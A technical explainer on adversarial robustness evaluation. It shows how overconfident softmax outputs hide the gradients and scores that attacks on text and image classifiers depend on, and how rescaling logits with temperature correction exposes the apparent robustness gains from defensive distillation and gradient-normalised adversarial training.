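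Temperature matters earlier if an attack adds up its estimates over several successive flips. At a temperature of 1, a flip made at a margin of 2 counts about seven times as much as an equally useful flip made at a margin of 4. At 0.1, it counts about 500 million times as much, so the last flip makes up almost all of the total.

### Fixed-length steps in embedding space

PGD normally takes steps of a fixed length. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, write the update as

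$$x_{i+1}=\mathrm{Proj}\bigl(x_i+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{normalize}(\nabla_x L)\bigr)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step length and Proj pulls the result back inside the permitted region. Normalising divides the gradient by its own length, so $(1-p)/T$ cancels. Another version keeps only the sign of each entry, which also removes the factor. Waghela, Sen and Rakshit (2024), in *Enhancing Adversarial Text Attacks on BERT Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, use sign-based steps in a text attack on BERT.

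Normalising a gradient can fail while its entries are still usable. Software usually squares the entries to find the gradient's length, and the square of $10^{-23}$ is too small for a 32-bit number, so the length can come out as zero once $m/T$ reaches roughly 50. Programs also often add a small constant to the length to avoid dividing by zero. If the constant is $10^{-8}$ and the true length is $4\times10^{-17}$, the step is only four billionths of its intended size. Steps that use only the sign of each entry avoid both problems.

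### Attacks that penalise poor edits

Some attacks look for the smallest change that works, or for one that keeps the text fluent and close to its original meaning. They maximise the loss minus a penalty:

$$L(x')-\lambda\,D(x',x)$$

For images, $D$ is usually the distance between the two pictures. For text, it could be a measure of awkwardness or lost meaning. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty, so the length of the loss gradient now matters. At a margin of 4, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 makes the loss gradient about 27 times shorter. Confidence is then 99.97%, which is too low for 32-bit rounding to interfere, but a penalty that was reasonable before may now keep the attack from changing anything.

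The attacker can lower $\lambda$, but no single value suits the whole search. At a temperature of 0.1, the factor grows from $4.2\times10^{-17}$ to 5 as the margin falls from 4 to zero. A penalty weak enough to let the attack start has almost no influence by the end, so the attack can then produce nonsense. With an underconfident model, rescaling $\lambda$ once restores the balance because the factor is small but nearly constant.

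Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, measured this effect on image classifiers with no defence. For one loss based on softmax outputs, the average gradient was about $2^{-20}$ near the original image and $2^{-1}$ at the closest adversarial example, roughly half a million times larger. They also compared seven losses on 1,000 attacks against a handwritten-digit classifier, each aimed at a randomly chosen wrong class. A loss based on the gap between logits succeeded every time, while one based on the gap between softmax probabilities succeeded in 44% to 74% of cases, depending on how the attack kept pixel values within range.

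### Defensive distillation

Saturated gradients first drew attention through a defence for image classifiers called defensive distillation. The developer follows four steps:

1. Train a network with its logits divided by a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Record the probabilities that this network gives to each training image.
3. Train a second network of the same design to reproduce those probabilities, again at a temperature of 100.
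4. Remove the temperature and use the second network.

Because the training loss divides the logits by 100, the distilled network learns to make them about 100 times larger. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of an image's logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. Once the temperature is removed, the distilled network is therefore about as confident as an ordinary network run at a temperature of 0.01.

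The defence looked very effective at first. On handwritten digits, raising the training temperature from 1 to 5 cut the success rate of an existing attack from 91% to 24%. At a temperature of 100, the rate was 0.5%.

That attack used gradients to choose which pixels to change, and its two versions failed for different reasons. One used gradients of the softmax outputs, and those gradients vanished. The other used gradients of the logits, which didn't vanish, but it weighted every class equally, including those with no chance of being chosen. Distillation magnified the irrelevant changes in those classes' logits.

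In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) repaired the attack by dividing the logits by the training temperature and then using softmax gradients. They also simplified the rule for choosing pixels. The repaired attack produced the intended wrong label for 96.4% of images and changed 4.7% of the pixels on average. It succeeded on only 86% of images against an ordinary network, so distillation had not made the classifier any harder to fool.

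Carlini and Wagner's longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, introduced stronger attacks that use the logit margin directly. These attacks succeeded on every image tested against networks distilled at a temperature of 100. To check whether temperature affected real robustness, they trained digit classifiers at temperatures from 1 to 100 and measured how far the attack had to move each image. The correlation between temperature and average distance was −0.05.

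The comparison of distilled and ordinary networks is a little less clear. For random target classes, the average distance to an adversarial example was 2.2 for distilled digit classifiers and 1.76 for ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the distances were 0.60 and 0.33. Carlini and Wagner call the difference slight, but distillation nearly doubled the distance on CIFAR-10, and they report the temperature correlation only for digits. Distillation may have made some adversarial examples more distant, but it clearly didn't remove them.

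Adversarial examples built against an ordinary network also fooled the distilled one, as long as the attack pushed them well past the ordinary network's decision boundary. Such an attack needs no gradients from the distilled network.

Dividing the logits by the temperature did not make the fast gradient sign method effective again, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. The method takes a single large step using the sign of each gradient entry. It was fairly weak to begin with, reaching a random target class for only 42% of digits on an ordinary network, so vanishing gradients were probably not its only problem.

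### Losses that depend less on the scale of the logits

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) tested the effect of logit scale on attacks against a published CIFAR-10 defence. They ran 100 steps of PGD on 1,000 test images after dividing the model's logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. With the original logits, almost every entry in the gradient was zero and PGD achieved very little. Dividing the logits was enough to make the attack effective.

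They also attacked the same model on the full test set without rescaling its logits. Accuracy on unedited images was 81.30%. PGD with the cross-entropy loss reduced it only to 78.94%, while PGD with the logit margin reduced it to 40.21%. The cross-entropy figure was the same for all six combinations of step size and momentum they tried, as one would expect if the gradient gave the attack almost no useful information.

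The margin-based loss, often called the Carlini-Wagner or CW loss, is simply the margin with its sign reversed:

$$\mathrm{CW}(x,y)=-l_y+\max_{i\neq y}l_i=-m$$

The margin loss, which subtracts the correct class's logit from the largest other logit, has no exponentials, so high confidence doesn't shrink its gradient. It still depends on scale, because dividing the logits by a temperature $T$ divides the loss and its gradient by $T$. For the news article with logits of 3.0 for sport, 1.0 for business and 0.5 for science, the loss is −2 at a temperature of 1 and −20 at 0.1. A developer could in principle choose a scale so extreme that this gradient vanished too.

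Croce and Hein's alternative, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), removes the dependence on scale:

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y)=-\frac{l_y-\max_{i\neq y}l_i}{l_{\pi_1}-l_{\pi_3}}$$

where $l_{\pi_1}$ and $l_{\pi_3}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. Dividing every logit by $T$ changes the top and bottom equally, so the ratio stays the same. The sport article scores −2.0/2.5 = −0.8 at any temperature.

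In practice, CW and DLR perform about equally well on average. Across 43 image models, the most consistent version of PGD left average accuracy at 54.84% with cross-entropy, 50.42% with CW and 50.47% with DLR. DLR had fewer bad failures. On individual models, CW was up to 21 percentage points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better. But CW did better on the saturated CIFAR-10 model, where DLR left accuracy at 44.45%.

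DLR needs at least three classes, so it doesn't work for a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. For their two-class ballot task, Mahmood and colleagues kept only the numerator, which is the CW loss. This loss is enough for a normalised attack on two classes, because the gradient of $-m$ has the right direction and its length doesn't depend on confidence.

### Vanishing gradients in models with no defence

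The ballot classifiers were trained in the ordinary way, and nobody had rescaled their logits. Mahmood and colleagues believe they are the first to report gradient masking in undefended models. They measured gradients on 500 filled and 500 blank bubbles. For ResNet-20, a convolutional network trained on clear examples of both, the gradient was zero at PGD's first step on all 1,000 images. For a smaller network, it was zero on all 500 filled bubbles but on none of the blank ones. On the blank ones, the true class's average probability had rounded to 1, but the wrong class's was still about $1.4\times10^{-21}$, so the wrong class's half of the gradient was not zero.

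They then attacked the models with Auto-PGD, Croce and Hein's version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. With cross-entropy, ResNet-20 kept 100% accuracy even when the attack could set every pixel to any value, but switching to the margin loss reduced its accuracy to zero.

The error was also large for changes too small to notice. A second ResNet-20, trained on a dataset that included ambiguous marks, had 16.8% accuracy when cross-entropy attacks could change each pixel by up to 4/255 of its range. At 16/255, accuracy rose to 64.7%. A larger limit allows every edit a smaller one does, so a reliable search could not have produced this increase. With the margin loss, accuracy was zero at both limits. The choice of loss made almost no difference for a support vector machine, whose gradients had not vanished on clear bubbles.

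### Choosing the best scale

If logits that are too large hide the gradient and logits that are too small shorten it, some scale in between should make it longest. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, calculate that scale. They divide the logits by the gap $\Delta$ between the two largest, then multiply by a number $t$. An earlier method fixed $t$ at 1. Yu and colleagues instead choose the value that maximises the part of the gradient that closes the gap. While the model is still correct, it is

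$$t^*=\frac{\Delta\,B(B-1)}{-S},\qquad B=\sum_j e^{t^*(l_j-l_{\pi_1})/\Delta},\qquad S=\sum_j(l_j-l_{\pi_1})\,e^{t^*(l_j-l_{\pi_1})/\Delta}$$

Because $t^*$ appears on both sides, the attacker has to solve for it numerically at every step. With two classes, the formula reduces to $t^*=1+e^{-t^*}$, which gives about 1.28 for any text. The best temperature is then $m/1.28$, where $m$ is the margin, and the resulting confidence is 78%. For a review with a margin of 4, the best temperature is about 3.1.

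The argument assumes that rounding adds an error of up to a fixed size, so a longer gradient has a smaller relative error. This assumption fits the calculation of $1-p$, where the error depends on the spacing of floating-point numbers near 1. It overstates the error in the wrong class's probability, which the computer stores with much finer spacing.

Yu and colleagues compared losses by running 100 steps of PGD on published image defences. On the saturated CIFAR-10 model that Croce and Hein had studied, accuracy was 79.12% under cross-entropy, 40.12% under the new loss and 40.07% under the plain margin loss. On every other model, the new loss improved on cross-entropy by less than 4 percentage points. It improved on fixing $t$ at 1 by at most 0.2 points, and was slightly worse on both ImageNet models.

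Rounding can't explain all of the smaller gains, because the new loss also beat the margin loss on most of the other models, and the margin loss has no exponentials to round away. With many classes, rescaling also changes how much each wrong class contributes to the gradient's direction, which may matter more than numerical error when a model isn't saturated. A two-class text classifier has only one wrong class, so rescaling doesn't have this advantage there.

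### The missing test on text

All four of Raina and colleagues' attacks are query-based, so they did not run a gradient-based attack on their overconfident or underconfident text classifiers. They treat the word rankings they compared as an approximation to the gradient, but they did not measure any derivatives.

They argue that when confidence is close to 1, the gradient of the probability is close to zero in most directions. A small gradient alone would not stop HotFlip or sign-based PGD, since both can use a gradient as small as $10^{-17}$. Whether those attacks would fail on the overconfident DeBERTa copy depends on the copy's temperature, which is not reported, and on the attacker's loss function.

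Some of the study's defences, including PGD, FreeLB and ASCC, also use gradients. If a model became saturated during training, these defences could lose the gradient signal that guides them, and the model would learn from perturbations that were not especially harmful.

The image results should apply to the last layer of a text encoder, which uses the same softmax and loss. They are less informative about the rest of a text attack, because the attacker still has to turn a direction in embedding space into real words or characters. That step can fail at any temperature, so if HotFlip fails on a saturated model, vanishing gradients may not be the cause. Repeating the attack with the margin loss would help separate the two causes.

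## Rescaling the outputs to recover the hidden adversarial examples

Extreme confidence hides the effects of useful edits but doesn't change the classifier's decisions. An evaluator can therefore attack a copy with less extreme probabilities, then use the resulting texts against the original. Raina and colleagues recommend this procedure, temperature correction, for all robustness evaluations. It has three steps:

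1. Choose a temperature $T_a$ for the attack.
2. Make a copy of the classifier that divides its logits by $T_a$, and run the attack on the copy.
3. Give the resulting texts to the untouched original and count how many it still labels correctly.

Rescaling doesn't change the order of the logits, so each text gets the same predicted class with or without it. Step 3 should therefore leave the result unchanged, but it catches mistakes in the set-up.

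If the developer has divided the logits by a temperature $T_d$, the attack runs at an overall temperature of $T_d\times T_a$. In the earlier example of a review with a margin of 4, the developer's temperature was 0.1 and TextFooler rejected the first swap. Setting $T_a$ to 10 makes the overall temperature 1, and TextFooler keeps all four swaps. Setting $T_a$ to 30 gives probabilities of 0.791, 0.731, 0.661, 0.583 and 0.458, which also fall with every swap, so the attack makes the same edits. The attacker doesn't need to know $T_d$, and only has to find a temperature at which rounding no longer interferes.

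### Fitting the temperature to clean texts

An evaluator can choose $T_a$ by minimising the negative log-likelihood on labelled validation texts, as a developer would to correct miscalibration. Raina and colleagues do this by gradient descent, with a learning rate of 0.01 and at most 5,000 steps. The method takes little compute because the evaluator runs the classifier once on each unedited text, saves the logits and never runs an attack.

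When a model is overconfident, the fitted temperature depends mostly on the texts it misclassifies. Suppose $T_d$ is 0.01 and a review has a margin of −2. The classifier is almost certain of the wrong answer, and the loss on that review is about 200. Doubling the temperature halves that loss. Correctly classified reviews have almost no loss, and raising the temperature adds little to it. If the classifier made no mistakes on the validation set, lowering the temperature would always improve the likelihood, so the fit would make the overconfidence worse.

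### Searching for the temperature that most helps the attack

The alternative is to search directly for the temperature that minimises $Q(T)$, the accuracy under attack on the validation texts when the copy's temperature is $T$. Gradient descent can't do this, because $Q$ stays constant until a text flips and then jumps. Raina and colleagues use Brent's method, which needs only the values of $Q$. The documentation for the Python library SciPy describes it as golden-section search sped up by parabolic interpolation. The method keeps three temperatures, and the middle one has the lowest accuracy found so far. It fits a parabola through known points and tries the temperature at the bottom of the curve. If that temperature looks unreliable, the method instead tries one about 38% of the way from the middle temperature to the farther of the other two.

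Raina and colleagues run this search with DeepWordBug on the validation set, then use the chosen temperature for all four attacks on the test set. Their published code first compares accuracy at temperatures of 1 and 10. If accuracy is lower at 10, the code searches between 1 and 1,000,000; otherwise, it searches between $10^{-10}$ and 1. It then runs Brent's method for up to ten iterations. The search can require about 15 complete attacks on the validation set, including those at the starting points.

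### The shape of the curve

Raina and colleagues describe $Q$ as almost convex, or roughly bowl-shaped. For a two-class task and an attack like TextFooler, the bowl should have a wide, flat bottom, because changing the temperature makes no difference until rounding begins.

For a review with a margin of 4, the 32-bit probability rounds to 1 when the overall temperature falls below about 0.2. At a temperature of about 400,000, a swap that lowers the margin by 0.1 becomes too small to register reliably. Between those limits, the attack makes essentially the same edits. The limits vary with each review's margin, so average accuracy should rise gradually at both ends of the range. DeepWordBug also adds some noise because it picks letters at random.

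A flat bottom in the accuracy curve makes the temperature easy to choose but can cause problems for Brent's method. SciPy requires accuracy at the middle starting point to be strictly lower than at both ends. For an overconfident model, the published code sets the middle point at about 500,000 and the upper end at 1,000,000. If $T_d$ were 0.01, the overall temperatures would be 5,000 and 10,000. Both are on the flat part of the curve, so their accuracies could tie. The paper reports results from this search on the overconfident copy, so perhaps DeepWordBug's randomness broke the tie, or the code that ran differed from the published version.

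### Results for the rescaled film-review classifiers

The table gives accuracy under attack in per cent for DeBERTa on Rotten Tomatoes, averaged over three training runs.

| Classifier | How $T_a$ was chosen | BAE | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No correction | 31.39 | 17.82 | 20.42 | 20.11 |
| Overconfident copy | Likelihood | 31.39 | 17.82 | 20.45 | 21.64 |
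| Overconfident copy | Direct search | 31.39 | 17.82 | 20.90 | 21.06 |
| Underconfident copy | Likelihood | 31.52 | 21.89 | 27.58 | 31.52 |
| Underconfident copy | Direct search | 31.44 | 17.82 | 20.86 | 21.98 |

Either method removes nearly all of the overconfident copy's apparent robustness, which had reached 54.4% under TextFooler. The BAE and TextFooler results return exactly to the original figures, as expected from the two-class invariance argument. PWWS comes close but doesn't match exactly, as expected, because it uses the sizes of the scores. After likelihood fitting, its result differs from the original by 0.03 percentage points, a net difference of one review across the three runs. DeepWordBug's results differ by 1 to 1.5 points, possibly because it chooses letters at random.

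After likelihood fitting, the formerly overconfident copy has a mean confidence of 90.4% on unedited reviews, compared with 97.1% for the original classifier, so the fitting didn't restore the original temperature. TextFooler and BAE still produce the same accuracy on both to two decimal places, which is strong evidence that the curve is flat over this range.

Mean confidence is a better guide to these fits than the paper's ECE values. Raina and colleagues list an ECE of 48.8% for the original classifier. But its accuracy is 89.0% and its mean confidence is 97.1%, so ECE on the same reviews can't exceed 14%, the sum of the error rate (11.0%) and the average gap between confidence and 100% (2.9%).

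The paper reports these corrections only for DeBERTa on film reviews. It gives no corrected figures for the rescaled AG News classifiers, although underconfidence had a much larger effect there. With four classes, temperature can change which edit the attack chooses, so a corrected copy may not match the original exactly. For the same reason, direct search might find a temperature that works better than the original.

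### Why likelihood fitting failed on the underconfident copy

Likelihood fitting didn't help against the underconfident copy. Accuracy rose from 21.0% to 21.9% under TextFooler and from 25.2% to 27.6% under PWWS. The DeepWordBug figure and its standard deviation are identical to BAE's, so the figure may be a copying error. Direct search brought accuracy under TextFooler back down to 17.82%.

Raina and colleagues suggest that gradient descent has more difficulty finding $T_a$ for an underconfident model because the value must lie between 0 and 1, whereas an overconfident model can use any value above 1. But a mildly underconfident model with a $T_d$ of 2 would need a $T_a$ of about 0.5, which is also between 0 and 1, and gradient descent should find that easily.

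The size of the gradient offers a simpler explanation. With $T_d$ at around 1.4 million, calibrating the copy would take a $T_a$ of roughly a millionth. For a correctly labelled review, the derivative of the loss with respect to $T_a$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial T_a}=(1-p)\,\frac{m}{T_d\,T_a^{2}}$$

With $p$ near one half and $m/T_d$ near 0.0000028, this is about 0.0000014 at $T_a=1$. With a learning rate of 0.01, each step of plain gradient descent would change the temperature by about 0.000000014. Without rounding, 5,000 such steps would lower it only from 1 to about 0.9999, and in 32-bit arithmetic each step is too small to change the stored value. Summing the loss over the 1,070 validation reviews instead of averaging it would make the steps larger, but the total change would still be less than 0.1.

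An optimiser that took steps of about 0.01 regardless of the gradient's size could move away from 1 but would probably overshoot a target of one millionth.

The copy's confidence after fitting suggests that the optimiser hardly changed $T_a$. Mean confidence fell from 50.00007% to 50.00004% on unedited reviews and from 50.00004% to 50.00002% on reviews that PWWS had edited, whereas a successful fit would have raised it to around 89%, close to the classifier's accuracy. At such high temperatures, the excess over 50% is inversely proportional to $T_a$, so the fitted $T_a$ was between about 1.4 and 2.1, allowing for rounding in the reported figures.

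That range includes 1.5, a common starting temperature. Raina and colleagues say that a public temperature-scaling program inspired their implementation. PyHealth, a library of machine-learning tools for healthcare, adapts the same program. Its version starts the temperature at 1.5 and uses an optimiser called L-BFGS with a learning rate of 0.01. In PyTorch, the software library that supplies the optimiser, the default tolerance for changes is $10^{-9}$. The first step here would change the loss by far less than that, so the optimiser would stop almost immediately and leave the temperature near 1.5. Raina and colleagues don't give their own starting value, but a fit stuck at 1.5 would explain the lower confidence. It would also explain the slightly higher accuracy under TextFooler and PWWS, because raising the temperature makes the rounding coarser.

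Direct search was easier because it didn't need to calibrate the model. A $T_a$ of 0.01 would leave the overall temperature at about 14,000 and mean confidence barely above 50%. But a swap that lowered the margin by 0.1 would change the probability by about 30 times the smallest step a 32-bit number can store, which is enough for TextFooler to detect. Brent's method can get close to 0.01 within ten iterations if it keeps moving towards the lower end of its range.

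### Platt scaling and transferred texts

Raina and colleagues also tried Platt scaling, a calibration method that rescales the logits and adds an offset. For two classes, it replaces the difference between the logits, $d$, with $ad+b$, where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. They used the multi-class version, again with 5,000 iterations and a learning rate of 0.01.

The results were unstable. Accuracy under TextFooler averaged 34.6% on the overconfident copy, with a standard deviation of 17.9 percentage points across runs. On the underconfident copy, rescaling raised accuracy from 21.0% to 70.3%, with a standard deviation of 18.0 points, so the intended correction made the classifier look more than three times as robust.

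The offset probably accounts for much of this, because it moves the boundary between the classes. Suppose the Platt-scaled copy changes its label when the original margin falls below 1.5. In the worked example, the attack would stop after the third swap, at a margin of 1, because the copy's label would have changed, but the original would still label the review correctly. Offsets are especially harmful to the underconfident copy, whose logits differ by only a few millionths. An offset of 0.00001 could outweigh those differences and give almost every review the same label, so the attack could change very few labels.

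Raina and colleagues rejected calibration methods that sort confidences into bins because the result isn't differentiable, but none of their four attacks uses derivatives. A more direct objection is that binning gives many texts the same confidence, which creates the ties that stall the search.

Another option is to find adversarial texts for one model and test them on another. Raina and colleagues took texts that fooled the original classifier and gave them to DDi-AT, a separate model trained with Danskin's Descent Direction that had also become extremely overconfident. The table gives DDi-AT's percentage accuracy under each attack.

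| Source of the texts | BAE | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on DDi-AT, no correction | 39.2 | 56.5 | 61.1 | 66.7 |
| Attack on the original classifier | 48.9 | 52.5 | 50.0 | 48.5 |

Transferred texts were more effective than an uncorrected attack in three of four cases, but much less effective than temperature correction, which reduced accuracy under TextFooler to about 18%. These attacks stop as soon as the first model's label changes, so many of the texts only just cross its decision boundary. DDi-AT has different weights and a slightly different boundary, which such texts may not cross. An attack that kept editing after its first success might transfer better, as Carlini and Wagner found with images. Temperature correction avoids the problem because the rescaled copy has the same boundary as its target.

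### Attackers who can't see the logits

Temperature correction needs the logits, which many real attackers don't have. If a company's web service returns only "positive, 1.0000", an outsider has nothing to rescale. Calling the robustness illusory might then seem misleading, since the attack does fail against the deployed system.

Some services return probabilities precise enough for an attacker to recover the developer's rescaled margin. For a two-class model, this margin equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. If the service returns full 32-bit probabilities of 1 and $4.2\times10^{-18}$, the attacker can calculate a margin of 40 and divide it by any chosen temperature. This works until the smaller probability rounds to zero, at a rescaled margin of roughly 100. It fails at a much smaller margin if the service reports only a few decimal places. It also can't restore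 the small differences that rounding removes from an underconfident service's probabilities.

Experiments on images show that distorted scores can hinder an attacker who sees only the classifier's outputs. In *Random Logit Scaling*, Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026) propose multiplying the logits by a new random number for every query. The predicted class stays the same, but the scores vary between queries and mislead the attacker's search. They tested the defence with the Square attack, which tries random square-shaped changes to an image and keeps those that move the scores towards a misclassification. Against an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier, the attack succeeded on every image it tried. With random factors between 0.5 and 1,000, its success rate fell to 43%, and the classifier lost no accuracy. In another experiment, averaging ten queries at each step raised the attack's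 success rate only slightly, from 36.3% to 42.5%.

Attackers may have better ways to beat this defence than averaging. Dashtbani and colleagues assume that the service returns the scaled logits. On a task with three or more classes, an attacker could therefore use Croce and Hein's difference of logits ratio, which doesn't depend on the scaling factor. Dashtbani and colleagues also broke a similar defence, AAA, which alters the logits so that the attack's loss rises and falls in waves. They modified the Square attack to reverse direction whenever it stopped making progress. This raised its success rate from 46% to 81%, but also raised the average number of queries per success from about 115 to 2,946.

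A label-only attack doesn't use the classifier's scores. It might start with a heavily edited review that the classifier gets wrong, then restore the original words one at a time as long as the label stays wrong. Rescaling the logits doesn't change the labels, so a label-only attack that made the same random choices would find the same text at any temperature. Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge that their defence doesn't stop label-only attacks, but point out that these attacks can need thousands of queries, while score-based attacks need dozens.

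Temperature correction proves that the adversarial texts exist and that anyone with the logits can find them, and label-only attacks show that an outsider has a way to reach them without relying on confidence. Neither establishes how many queries an outsider would need against a saturated text classifier, or whether the service would notice and block the attack first. Raina and colleagues ran no label-only attacks and didn't test a deployed service, but they note that direct search would send a service many similar texts, which might look suspicious, whereas likelihood fitting needs only ordinary ones.

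The protection could therefore be real against an outsider with a limited number of queries. But it comes from restricting what the service reveals, and a developer could get at least as much protection by returning only the predicted label from an ordinary classifier. A researcher comparing training methods has the logits anyway, so limited access is no reason to leave out the correction.

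## How much of the gain from adversarial training is real

Most of the largest gains that Raina and colleagues measured on film reviews disappear after temperature correction. Their standard DeBERTa classifier labels 17.8% of reviews correctly after a TextFooler attack. Adversarial training moves that figure to between 15.1% and 22.4%, and correction barely changes the results. Also normalising the training gradients (rescaling each one to the same length) raises the figures above 54%, but correction lowers them to between 15% and 19%. Normalisation alone has a similar effect, with the standard classifier scoring 47.2% before correction and 18.8% after it.

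The table shows accuracy under attack, in per cent, before and after correction with a temperature fitted to clean texts. DDi-AT is the method based on Danskin's Descent Direction.

| Training method | Gradients normalised | Unedited reviews | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug | BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | 89.0 | 17.8 → 17.8 | 20.4 → 20.5 | 20.1 → 20.1 | 31.4 → 31.4 |
| Augmentation | No | 87.1 | 22.4 → 22.4 | 26.1 → 26.0 | 37.4 → 37.5 | 34.7 → 34.7 |
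| PGD | No | 88.2 | 19.9 → 19.9 | 26.7 → 26.7 | 26.1 → 26.1 | 33.7 → 33.7 |
| FreeLB | No | 88.7 | 19.5 → 19.5 | 24.6 → 24.4 | 24.5 → 24.5 | 32.5 → (misprint) |
| ASCC | No | 87.8 | 15.1 → 15.1 | 23.5 → 23.5 | 26.8 → 26.8 | 33.6 → 33.6 |
| Standard | Yes | 88.6 | 47.2 → 18.8 | 53.0 → 21.4 | 59.1 → 21.1 | 33.7 → 32.4 |
| PGD | Yes | 88.6 | 58.0 → 17.7 | 64.5 → 25.2 | 67.0 → 25.7 | 39.9 → 33.7 |
| ASCC | Yes | 87.8 | 54.3 → 15.1 | 64.0 → 23.5 | 67.4 → 26.8 | 40.0 → 33.6 |
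| DDi-AT | Yes | 87.9 | 56.5 → 18.4 | 61.1 → 23.1 | 66.7 → 22.9 | 39.2 → 31.8 |

The misprint is a corrected figure of 88.74% for FreeLB under BAE, which is the model's accuracy on unedited reviews.

DDi-AT shows how large the inflation can be. Under TextFooler, its apparent gain over the standard classifier falls from 38.7 percentage points to 0.5 after correction, and the corrected gain has a standard deviation of 3.0 points across training runs. The gain falls from 40.7 points to 2.7 under PWWS and from 46.6 to 2.8 under DeepWordBug. Searching directly for the temperature that most helps the attack gives nearly the same results (18.9% under TextFooler and 22.2% under PWWS).

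Comparing DDi-AT with a standard classifier that also had normalised gradients would remove only part of the inflation. That classifier scores 47.2% under TextFooler, so DDi-AT would still appear 9.3 points better, even though after correction it is 0.4 points worse.

The gains without normalisation are much smaller, but they remain after correction. PGD adds 2.1 points under TextFooler and about 6 under both PWWS and DeepWordBug, but it lowers accuracy on unedited reviews by 0.7 points. Augmentation adds 4.5 points under TextFooler and 17.3 under DeepWordBug. The DeepWordBug gain is weak evidence of robustness to unfamiliar attacks, because the same attack produced the extra training texts. Under TextFooler, which substitutes synonyms, ASCC scores 2.7 points below standard training even though it trains on mixtures of synonyms. Its results vary by 2.2 points between runs, so the loss may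 be due to chance.

### How DDi-AT chooses each update

Ordinary adversarial training updates the model's weights against one harmful perturbation of each example. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), the paper behind PGD training, justifies this with Danskin's theorem from optimisation. If the theorem applies, the gradient at the worst perturbation gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. The paper acknowledges that the theorem's assumptions don't strictly hold for neural networks, but the worst-case loss still fell consistently in its experiments.

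*Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre et al., 2023) gives a counterexample to this use of the theorem. An example can have several equally harmful perturbations, and an update that protects against one may make another more harmful, so the worst-case loss can rise whatever the learning rate.

For instance, a model might have two weights and face two equally harmful perturbations, A and B, whose losses have gradients (2, 1) and (−1, 1). A small step against A's gradient lowers the loss on A but raises the loss on B, because the gradients point in partly opposite directions. One third of A's gradient plus two thirds of B's gives (0, 1), and a small step against that lowers both losses equally.

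DDi-AT looks for such a combination at every update:

1. Run PGD on the word embeddings of a batch of texts several times, from different starting points. Each run produces a differently perturbed copy of the batch.
2. For each copy, compute the gradient of the average loss with respect to the model's weights.
3. Find the shortest weighted average of these gradients. The averaging weights can't be negative and must add up to one.
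4. Divide the result by its own length and move the model's weights in the opposite direction.

Step 4 normalises the gradient that updates the classifier, fixing its length. This differs from the normalisation inside PGD, which fixes how far the attack moves a text's embeddings. Latorre and colleagues' theory concerns the best direction for an update, and normalising doesn't change the direction. But it does mean that a batch with almost no loss can change the model as much as a batch full of mistakes.

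On CIFAR-10 images, Latorre and colleagues found that their method gained robustness faster than PGD early in training and was more stable. PGD still did better on networks that combine ReLU units with batch normalisation, both common components, and the researchers could not explain why. Raina and colleagues tested their own adaptation of the method on text, with different models and attacks, so their results don't show that the image gains were illusory. Volkan Cevher is an author of both papers.

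### Normalisation raises the confidence

To find out which part of DDi-AT caused the overconfidence, Raina and colleagues trained DeBERTa with DDi-AT and with standard training. They tried each method with the gradient normalised, clipped (shortened only if it exceeded a limit) and unchanged.

| Training method | Treatment of gradients | Accuracy on unedited reviews | Mean confidence, unedited reviews | Mean confidence, reviews edited by PWWS |
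|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 89.0% | 97.08% | 86.04% |
| Standard | Clipped | 88.9% | 97.02% | 86.74% |
| Standard | Normalised | 88.6% | 99.96% | 99.93% |
| DDi-AT | None | 88.2% | 96.98% | 86.16% |
| DDi-AT | Clipped | 88.3% | 97.16% | 86.12% |
| DDi-AT | Normalised | 87.9% | 99.97% | 99.91% |

Normalisation accounts for almost all of the increase in confidence. DDi-AT without normalisation is no more confident than standard training, so combining several perturbations isn't the cause. Adding normalisation to standard training makes it as overconfident as DDi-AT. Accuracy on unedited reviews changes by less than half a point in either case, so a developer who tracked only accuracy wouldn't notice the problem.

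This experiment measured confidence rather than accuracy under attack, but the earlier table gives both for standard training. Normalising the gradients during standard training raised accuracy under TextFooler from 17.8% to 47.2%, and correcting the temperature removed nearly all of the increase. The two results are strong evidence that normalisation produces the illusion of robustness by making the model overconfident.

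Clipping is safe here because it leaves short gradients short. A very low limit might not be safe, because if nearly every gradient exceeded it, clipping would rescale nearly all of them to the same length, as normalisation does.

### Why normalised gradients might inflate the logits

The experiment identifies the cause but doesn't show how it works. A likely but untested explanation starts with the cross-entropy loss. Once a classifier labels every training text correctly, it can always lower the loss further by scaling up all its logits. The loss never reaches zero, so the logits have no point at which to stop growing. Their growth normally slows because the gradient shrinks as the loss falls.

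A toy model shows how much difference this makes. Suppose a two-class model has a single weight, which equals the margin $m$ on every training text. The gradient has length $1-p=1/(1+e^{m})$, where $p$ is the probability of the true class. If the learning rate is $\eta$ and the margin starts at zero, then after $t$ small updates

$$\text{ordinary: } m+e^{m}\approx 1+\eta t\qquad\qquad\text{normalised: } m=\eta t$$

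In ordinary training, the margin grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of updates, but with normalised gradients it grows in direct proportion to the number of updates. The margins below are for a learning rate of 0.1.

| Updates | Ordinary gradients | Normalised gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.2 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 6.9 | 1,000 |

At a temperature of 1, TextFooler's signal disappears when the margin exceeds about 17.3. The model with normalised gradients passes that margin after 174 updates, while the ordinary model would need more than 300 million.

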